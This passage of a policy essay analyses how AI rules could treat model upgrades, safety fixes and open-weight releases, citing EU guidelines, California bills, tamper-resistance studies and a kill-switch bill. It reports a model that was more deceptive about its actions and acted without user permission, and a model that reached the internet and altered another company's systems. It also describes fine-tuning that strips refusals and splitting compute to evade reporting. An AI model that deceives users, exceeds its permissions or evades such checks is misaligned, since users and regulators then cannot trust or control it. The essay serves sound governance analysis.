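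A rule can exclude small changes by setting a compute threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply such a threshold to downstream modifiers, companies that alter someone else's model. A modifier takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The modifier's duties cover only the modification, so it documents the change and the new training data rather than the whole model.

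The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute because a given modification usually takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would exceed the one-third threshold in 2025 and expected more to do so later. Composer 2 is well above the threshold, according to Cursor's figures. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed is well below it. Even the most compute-intensive example, which used carefully cleaned science and maths data, took about 10% of the original compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that regulators would still judge case by case whether a modification is significant.

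The original developer faces no such test. Everything it does to a model after the large pretraining run starts, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists this among the details the Commission added in the final text. This makes sense in the AI Act because the developer's duties continue throughout that life. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the risks, including before key decisions.

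Under a default-halt rule, the same definition would leave a large gap. Every upgrade would count as part of a model that had already passed its checkpoint, so the developer would never reach another.

California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier AI, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model can therefore become covered after release, and developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into smaller runs. The FRONTIER Act would count later training in a similar way.

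Once a model is covered, SB 53 requires a new transparency report when the developer deploys a "substantially modified version". Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Leaving that decision to the developer is tolerable when the consequence is publishing a report, but under a halt rule the company would be deciding whether the halt applied to its own upgrade.

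An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It would have treated unmodified copies and copies combined with other software as derivatives of the original. The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both chambers of the California Legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

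SB 1047 dealt with scaffolding better than the other laws did. It defined a post-training modification broadly enough to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and integrating it into other software. The original developer's testing procedure had to assess the risks from such changes, which put part of the burden on the developer before anyone had made them. But the definition of derivatives had an odd gap. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although cheaper fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

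A capability re-test measures the result of an upgrade, regardless of how the developer made it. The developer runs a fixed set of tests after each upgrade, and the model goes back to review if its scores rise by more than an agreed margin. Of the ways to decide whether a model counts as new, this is the only one that would directly detect a gain from better scaffolding or more computation per answer. The re-test need not be expensive. A full run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4. Tests of biological or hacking ability also need experts, who are harder to find than computing power.

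The margin has to apply to safety results as well as capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of a model it had released less than a month earlier. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. A test that measured only capability could have passed this upgrade. A compute fraction could also have missed it if the extra training was short.

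Another proposal is to count the computation used to answer questions as well as the computation used for training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the two logarithms, which would look like a·log T + b·log I for training compute T and answering compute I. On this measure, giving a model ten times as much computation per answer always adds the same amount, b·log 10. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and it would be awkward in law because answering compute changes from one question to the next. A regulator could use the largest amount the developer offers to any customer, but anyone running an open-weight model could exceed it.

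Compute tests also depend on the regulator finding out about the runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed chip safeguard called FlexHEG, which would record a chip's work and could prove that certain operations had not taken place. With it, a company might show that it had served a model for six months without training it. The design is at an early stage, and ordinary business records would be easier to obtain in some cases. For example, Moonshot says that Cursor used a platform hosted by Fireworks AI, which presumably recorded the computing hours it provided.

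*Beyond Training* reports a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but not sufficient on their own. That seems right for upgrades, because a re-test can detect a problem only after the training that caused it.

### Four small upgrades

Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and a company gives it four upgrades of 1.5 × 10^25 each.

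| Upgrade | Compute of this upgrade as a share of the base | All upgrades so far as a share of the base | Compute of this upgrade as a share of the previous version | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 17% | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 25% | 100% | 14% | 1.2 × 10^26 |

If the rule applies to each upgrade separately, none reaches the one-third limit, and the company doubles the model's training compute without a review. A single run adding the same compute would have been 100% of the base, well over the limit. Comparing each upgrade with the previous version makes the test even weaker, because the training compute used as the base grows with each upgrade.

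The model meets a cumulative one-third test at the second upgrade, when the upgrades' combined compute reaches 50% of the base model's. It crosses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 at the third. SB 1047's fine-tuning provision would never have applied, because each upgrade uses half the required compute and the base model was too small to be a covered model. The Ban Act's 10^25 threshold would cover the model from the start.

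The European test also depends on whether the modifier knows how much compute the base model used. If another company made the base model and keeps that figure secret, and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the first upgrade would exceed. If the original developer made all four upgrades, none of them would create a new model.

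A cumulative test must also specify how the count restarts after a review. Suppose a reviewer accepts a new safety case after the second upgrade. If the limit becomes a third of the version just reviewed, it rises to 3 × 10^25. The third and fourth upgrades together add exactly that much, so they don't exceed the limit and the company avoids another review. If the limit stays at a third of the original base, or 2 × 10^25, the fourth upgrade triggers a review. Keeping the original base is safer, because otherwise each review allows a larger unreviewed change than the last.

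Measurement error could matter as much as the choice of threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the developer's best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the reported figure. If a rule with a 10^26 threshold allowed the same margin, a company could report 9.3 × 10^25 after the fourth upgrade when the true total was 1.2 × 10^26. A deliberately low figure would break the rule, but a regulator might struggle to prove intent. When a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, the Commission also leaves the compute used to train the larger model out of the small model's total.

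None of these calculations would change if the company also moved the model to a better harness. A workable rule would combine a cumulative limit with a re-test and require notice before a developer gives a model a new kind of tool or permission.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long had to decide when a changed aircraft is a new one. A manufacturer gets a type certificate for a design and can later apply to amend the certificate. Under the US rule on changed products, an altered aircraft must meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. There are exceptions for changes that are not significant, for parts the change doesn't affect, and for standards that would be impractical to meet or would add little to safety. If a change is extensive enough, the manufacturer needs a new certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also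 consider each change together with relevant earlier ones, so on paper the rule has a cumulative test.

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate, and let Boeing keep an older crew alerting system that did not meet the current standard. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down.

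Boeing first designed its MCAS software for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off. FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the extension, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system. MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

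Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX close to earlier 737s, because pilots could then switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training. An AI company would have a similar reason to describe an upgrade as small, because it would avoid months of waiting if the upgrade counted as minor.

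In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, recommended that regulators evaluate every change by how it affects the whole aircraft. For AI, that would mean testing the whole upgraded system instead of reading a list of changes. Suppose a developer gives a model permanent memory in March and lets it run code in June. Each change may look harmless, but together they let the model store a program in one session and run it in another. A reviewer who examines only the June change could miss this.

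The MAX case shows that telling a regulator to consider earlier changes is not enough. The regulator also needs a full description of the current system, and the manufacturer needs a duty to report when it expands a feature after the first assessment. Requiring a new certificate might not have prevented the crashes. The FAA spent about five years on the amendment, and a fresh certification could have missed the flaw if it had relied on the same incomplete information about MCAS.

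### Safety fixes and relabelled upgrades

The Ban Act's pause would apparently block urgent repairs, and any rule that sends every change to review would delay them. But an exemption for safety fixes would give companies a reason to label ordinary upgrades as safety fixes.

Safety repairs and capability upgrades are often hard to separate. InstructGPT was an attempt to make a model follow people's intentions, which is a safety aim, but it also produced the largest gain that Davidson and colleagues reported. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning to create future GPT-6 models. That training could make the model both more honest and better at hacking, and a company could truthfully call the whole run a repair.

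Possible wordings of the rule differ in how well they handle three cases. In the first, the developer trains a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. In the second, the developer adds thousands of difficult coding problems to that same training. In the third and hardest, the developer retrains a deceptive model at length to make it more honest, which also makes it more capable.

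An exemption for changes "made to improve safety" would let all three through, because the developer can truthfully claim a safety purpose for each. Changing "made" to "made solely" should exclude the added coding problems, but the long honesty training would still pass. The regulator would need to see the training data and the scoring rules to enforce the stricter wording.

A size limit is easier to check. If fixes could use at most 0.1% of the base model's training compute, the limit for the model in the worked example would be 6 × 10^22 operations. That would probably be enough to teach a refusal, and it would exclude long reinforcement learning runs. But training WebGPT to use a web browser took only about 0.01% of the original training compute and produced a gain of over 13 on a question-answering test. A company could fit a useful upgrade under the limit, especially by using the exemption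 repeatedly, so the limit would have to apply to the combined compute of all fixes since the last review.

An exemption for changes that "only restrict" a model would cover filters, the removal of tools, and a return to an earlier approved version. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable would qualify, as long as the rule treated it as a separate safeguard. This wording is the safest for immediate use, because a restriction is unlikely to make the model more capable. The exemption wouldn't help with a model that deceives its users during ordinary work, since a filter can't reliably recognise every false statement. Retraining the model to refuse would need a separate provision, because it changes the weights.

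The best wording probably combines these limits with a test of the retrained model. A developer could restrict a model at any time and notify the regulator afterwards. It could retrain the model without prior approval only to fix a hazard it had reported, within a small cumulative compute limit, and with no training data or rewards for other purposes. It would then have to show within, say, 30 days that the hazard had decreased and that scores on a fixed set of capability tests had stayed within the margin of error. The refusal training should pass. The coding problems would break the rule against training for other purposes, and if the company hid them, the tests after retraining might reveal them. The long honesty training would go to ordinary review.

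That last result may seem harsh when the flaw is serious, but aviation offers a way to handle it. The FAA grounded the MAX from March 2019 until November 2020, when it approved a revised version of MCAS and other changes. Boeing had time to work on the repair, and no passengers flew on the aircraft in the meantime. An AI developer could likewise train and test a long repair under supervision while customers used an earlier approved version. If the developer missed the 30-day deadline for a smaller fix, it would have to restore the previous weights and block the dangerous use with a filter, or switch the model off if no filter worked.

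## Safety cases for new open-weight releases

A developer can restrict, roll back or withdraw a model it serves, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. Under a default-halt rule, there is therefore only one chance to review an open-weight release, and the safety case has to cover what strangers may do with the model years later.

### Why publication can't be undone

Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it, post it on another website or pass it on privately. Popular models spread quickly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

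The developer's safeguards also depend on the user's cooperation. Filters are separate programs, and users who run the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they come with the download, but further training can remove them. A company that fine-tunes the model for a harmless job can even weaken its refusals without noticing.

The developer receives no logs from these copies, so it learns about misuse only if somebody reports it. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

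Anthropic could withdraw Fable and bring it back behind a new classifier only because it had never published the weights.

### What the safety case has to show

An open-weight model's safety case can go out of date just as a served model's can, but nobody can then disable the copies already released.

Let h(t) be the yearly probability, t years after release, that somebody causes a catastrophe with the model's help, and let L be the regulator's limit. The developer of a served model has to show that h(t) stays below L until the next review, while the developer of an open-weight model has to show this for as long as usable copies exist. The open-weight developer also has to calculate h(t) for the most dangerous version that anyone could feasibly make by year t, because attackers may not use the version it tested.

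That risk can rise even though the original file never changes. Suppose it costs $1 million to turn a released model into a dangerous one, and better methods and cheaper chips halve the cost every year. After five years it would cost about $31,000, which many more people could afford. A safety case that relied on that expense might have been right in the first year but badly wrong by the fifth.

Risk can also fall, as software companies patch old vulnerabilities or governments get better at stopping outbreaks. But the developer doesn't control any of this, so its safety case should count only defences that are already in place.

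A workable safety case would show that the most dangerous version of the model that skilled people can make today is well short of the dangerous level. It would then add a margin for later progress, because nobody can prove a claim about every future technique. This is the inability argument from Buhl and colleagues' sketch, applied to modified versions of the model. Arguments based on monitoring, filters or banning accounts no longer work once the weights are public.

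The margin should be larger than for a served model because wrongly accepting a release is permanent, while a developer who is wrongly refused can return six months later with better evidence. That is also a good reason to require developers to serve a model for a while before they publish its weights, since outsiders often find weaknesses quickly, as they did with Fable.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

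Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its biology and cybersecurity abilities.

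After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. OpenAI's case for release therefore depended on what the model was unable to do.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

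The extra cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

That explanation is less reassuring than the scores because better scaffolding can sometimes fix general weaknesses of this kind, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple. A test in August 2025 was therefore weaker evidence about hacking in 2027 than in the autumn of 2025.

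OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The conclusion seems reasonable for the attacker OpenAI imagined. But the tests involved only a modest amount of further training, unlike Cursor's later work on Composer 2.5. OpenAI also did not test a return to pretraining, which could have restored the biology documents it had filtered out.

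The study supports a claim about biological and cyber misuse by a well-funded attacker in 2025. It doesn't cover AI research ability, which OpenAI considered too far below the High threshold to test, or the risk that a modified model deceives its user. OpenAI also designed the attack, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Under a default-halt rule, a reviewer should repeat at least part of the work.

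### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method, and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

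Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The limit on lost ability matters because some heavily altered models comply with every request but are no longer capable enough to help anyone. Given these scores, a developer cannot base a safety case for open weights on refusals, though the scores don't establish that a dangerous answer would work in practice.

A newer study, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), explains why good results for these defences tend not to last. It applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion parameters and attacked each combination at three training speeds, keeping the attack the same but running it longer. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of scale. With one model at the fastest speed, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the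 undefended one.

There were exceptions. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities as they removed its refusals. But the defender has to finish before release, usually planning for an attack of limited length, while the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the finished weights. A report that a defence survived 500 steps of training therefore mostly reflects the test's chosen length. A reviewer should ask for harmfulness results at increasing levels of attack effort and check whether harmfulness levels off well before attackers would run out of money.

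In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models from the start. They removed documents that a filter had flagged as related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did much worse on questions about threat-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

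The filtered models also resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what models with defences added after pretraining withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much, and that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They think getting good data may be the bigger obstacle. The fairly harmless collection of texts and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

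A more basic limit of filtering is that a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave it one, so a search tool may supply some of what the filter removed. Adding another defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. The models were also small and weak for their time, and they were tested with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor substitute for laboratory work.

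OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

Filtering best supports a safety case when the danger depends on scarce factual knowledge, such as some of what a person would need to make a biological weapon. It is less likely to work for hacking, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming that a useful model needs. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering prevents tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, such as producing toxic text. It probably wouldn't prevent a tendency to deceive users either, for the same reason.

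### When similar models are already public

OpenAI also asked whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. This marginal-risk argument judges a release by the danger it adds beyond that of models people can already download.

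The argument is strong because, if an attacker can get the same help from a public model, refusing a new one protects nobody and denies its benefits to everyone else. It is stronger for open weights than for served models because a regulator can't restrict models people have already downloaded. If a company defends a served model by pointing to its rivals, as Anthropic did with Fable, the regulator can restrict the rivals too.

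Limiting how much dangerous ability each release may add doesn't limit the total, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, a score of 80 would be unacceptable, and a developer may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model. After n releases the best score can be as high as 60 + 3n, so the seventh release can reach 81 even though every developer truthfully claimed that its own model added little.

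Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models. Something like this could already be happening. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that OpenAI used for comparison. A later developer can now compare its model with gpt-oss instead.

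Marginal comparisons are also hard to make fairly. OpenAI did not retrain its rivals' models to be dangerous, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. A comparison can also understate an advance, because two models with the same scores may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or what hardware they need. More people can use the same ability if the model is easier to fine-tune or run.

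A default-halt rule could fix the baseline at the cut-off date and also set an absolute ceiling. In the example, every new model would then have to score 63 or lower, however many developers had published before it. This is the same remedy as a cumulative limit on upgrades. If a foreign company then published a model that scored 70, a developer held to 63 could fairly complain that the limit would prevent little harm. The regulator could then raise the baseline, but it should do so by a public decision and leave the ceiling at 80.

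### Tiers, review and the case for openness

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Developers could still release most models to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, as some biomedical databases do with sensitive records. It could also offer a sandbox where researchers experiment on the model without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They don't think their proposal requires developers to withdraw existing models, many of which may be low-risk.

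The tiers would fit a default-halt rule well, but they need different safety cases. A sandbox leaves the developer in control, so its safety case can resemble one for a served model. Vetted downloads are much closer to publication, because any recipient could leak the weights. If 50 laboratories hold the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%. The developer should either keep the group very small or show that the model would be acceptable if it became public.

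The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this makes no sense, because any reason to review a closed model applies equally to an open one. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a contractor's error let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and it would be strange if doing so exempted the newer model from review. Under a default-halt rule, such an exemption would reward companies for publishing weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

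Some critics say that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. Reviewing the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did, answers this objection better than MacCarthy does. He argues that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. He is right that safeguards are worth having, since most users will never remove them, but a removable safeguard is not good evidence that a model is safe against a determined attacker.

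MacCarthy nevertheless thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea. They let small companies adapt a strong model without asking its maker, which puts some competitive pressure on the largest developers. Özcan and colleagues mention large economic gains from open science and open-source software, but say direct evidence about advanced open models is limited.

Open weights also benefit research. The studies of tampering all required researchers to alter a model's weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could continue the work. When a model is available only through a hosted service, outsiders can usually do only what its maker permits.

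Open weights also spread power, which matters more under a halt because a few companies might hold the only strong models for years. A release can't be undone, which makes it dangerous, but if Fable and Mythos had been open-weight, the users abroad who lost access to them in June 2026 would have kept any copies they had downloaded.

A safety case is about risk, so the regulator should account for these benefits in advance, when it sets the risk limit. If developers could cite them for each release, nearly every model would qualify for special treatment. Researchers can do a lot with sandboxes and small models, and most of the tampering experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. A strict rule would do more harm to competition and independence, which require weights that people can keep.

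### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu wanted to pass it before the end of this Congress.

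The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require the company to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

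The text does not expressly forbid publishing weights. Its effect on open models depends on who runs them, as the table shows for companies and systems above both money thresholds.

| What the company does | Is it covered? | What it must be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Serves its own closed model | Yes | Its service |
| Publishes weights but runs no service | Probably not | Nothing |
| Publishes weights and also serves the model | Yes | Its service; downloaded copies are unclear |
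| Serves another company's open-weight model | Yes | Its service |

The unclear entry comes from the word "of" in the requirement that a company be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If this means the system the company runs, the duty covers only its own servers and the cloud computers it rents. If it means any copy of a model the company developed, the company can't comply once someone else has downloaded the weights. Publishing the weights would then expose it to penalties of up to $2 million a day, which amounts to a ban.

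The narrower reading is more natural. The bill identifies companies by what they operate and offer, and a company can end "user access" only where it provides that access. After an emergency order, the company must notify other operators and users "to the extent practicable", which suggests the drafters did not expect the company to control every copy. Congress would also normally be explicit about a policy as major as a ban on open release.

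The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a duty on developers of the most powerful systems but doesn't mention published weights. It quotes a supporter who thinks advanced models should "never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Taken literally, that principle would rule out open release, but it isn't in the bill.

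Whether open-weight models are covered could change without a new vote in Congress. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems. One factor to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The bill doesn't specify whether publishing weights should count for or against coverage, so one Secretary could exempt open-weight models and the next could try to include every download.

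The duty also probably doesn't cover a company that publishes its weights and leaves the hosting to others, or any host that earns less than $500 million from the model. An entirely new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it may not be covered until the following January, unless the revenue test counts a company's covered systems together. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use, although such copies are just as hard to shut down.

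Neither reading would replace a safety case. The narrow one would not restrict open release, however dangerous the model, while the broad one would stop a large company from publishing even a harmless model if the company also sold access to it. Congress could avoid both problems by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that a company runs and letting the default-halt rule determine whether the company may publish the weights.

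## Open weights already released

A default-halt rule can put its duties on the developer when the developer is serving a model or planning a release. Once people have downloaded the weights, it is unclear who should bear those duties. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified networks with no internet connection, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. A company in Jakarta or a student with a rented server can run it too. If a rule required a safety case for gpt-oss-120b, it is not obvious who would have to write it, or what would stop if nobody did.

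### Who could file a safety case

ARI's *After Mythos*, a commentary from a US policy group, argues that safety cases can constrain decisions that involve a developer, including the decision to publish weights, but not the ways capabilities spread without the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model to do harm. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights and so has an interest in the answer.

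The developer knows the most about the model but can do very little if it fails a review. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that someone who runs downloaded weights on their own doesn't buy the developer's service, so the developer has no account to close. The model's licence may not restrict use either. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model.

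Other candidates have more control but less information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so a cloud company or a bank could not describe how the developer trained the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that under EU law, developers who release models under free and open-source licences generally don't owe documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24, so OpenAI probably owes those companies no such documentation.

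| Who | What it could write a safety case for | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The model as published, and the worst version it can build | Its own hosted service and later releases |
| Hosting site | Offering the files for download | New downloads from that site |
| Cloud provider | Running the model for customers | Use and training on its own chips |
| Large user | Its own use of the model | That use |
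| Modifier | The altered version | Its own training, and publication of the result |

Nobody in the table could file for gpt-oss-120b as a whole, because nobody controls all the copies. But each could file for its own activity and could stop it if the case failed. A rule for released weights therefore works better if it applies to activities rather than to the model. It would also need to exempt small-scale use, since a regulator that can barely review 40 served models can't review every student who runs the model on a laptop.

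The maker should still have to retest its published models as testing methods improve and warn people about what it finds. This duty could reasonably last for years after release, but a foreign company might ignore it and a bankrupt one couldn't carry it out.

### Removal from hosting sites

A regulator could order sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take a model down. This would stop people who look for the model on a well-known site and break software that downloads it automatically. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control.

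Copies could soon reappear elsewhere or under other names. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Hosting sites can look for technical traces of the original model in a renamed copy, but a skilled person can remove those traces. An American order also wouldn't bind a site such as ModelScope in China.

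Lawful users would lose a convenient source of the weights and possibly the warnings that came with them. Documentation already gets lost or goes out of date as people copy models between repositories, and removal would push the weights toward sites with no documentation. A site could reduce this harm by taking down only the weights and leaving up the documentation and safety notices.

Versions with their safeguards stripped out are a better target for removal than the original models. Most people can't strip out safeguards themselves, but they don't have to if a professional team does it and publishes the result. Removing these versions would inconvenience unskilled attackers without affecting most lawful users. Researchers who study them could apply for access.

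### Conditions on cloud services

Cloud providers could be required to identify their customers, report large training jobs and refuse to run certain models that lack an accepted safety case. Unlike hosting sites, they can stop an activity already under way. These requirements would affect anyone who needs many chips for a short time, including most small companies that want to modify a large model.

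Customers can evade the conditions by buying chips, renting them abroad or dividing the work among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls dividing the work "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reports. Each provider sees a job below the reporting threshold, and only someone with records from all of them could add the jobs together.

Conditions are much less effective at limiting use than at limiting training. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A cloud provider would have to inspect very ordinary workloads to find a model in use.

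That inspection is the main burden on lawful users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists local control of sensitive data among the reasons companies choose open weights, along with customisation, lower running costs and independence from any one supplier. A hospital with its own machines could avoid the inspection, but a smaller clinic that rents them could not. Limiting the strictest checks to large training jobs would spare the clinic too.

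### Bans on possession

Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a much stricter rule. Article II of this draft treaty would require countries to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The articles contain no exemption for existing models. Read literally, they would make it illegal to keep a copy of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or gpt-oss-120b, or to continue serving any model above the limit.

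Below the cap, Miotti would require anyone who develops or uses a system above 10^21 FLOP to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, which might include risk assessments and outside audits. This is close to requiring a safety case from every user. A bank could manage that, but the threshold is so low that it would also cover small research models. The ones O'Brien and colleagues built took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text.

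The treaty also requires emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Its example is withdrawing API access, which would not affect copies already downloaded.

A possession ban would probably persuade companies, universities and hosting sites to delete their copies, but it would do little about copies on private drives. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem even for a developer under inspection, and thousands of unknown downloaders would be harder to check. The people most willing to break the law would keep the model, while researchers and security teams would lose access to it. The reported possession ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same weakness. Such a ban might be justified for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself, but not for every model above a compute threshold.

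### The 2025 draft agreement

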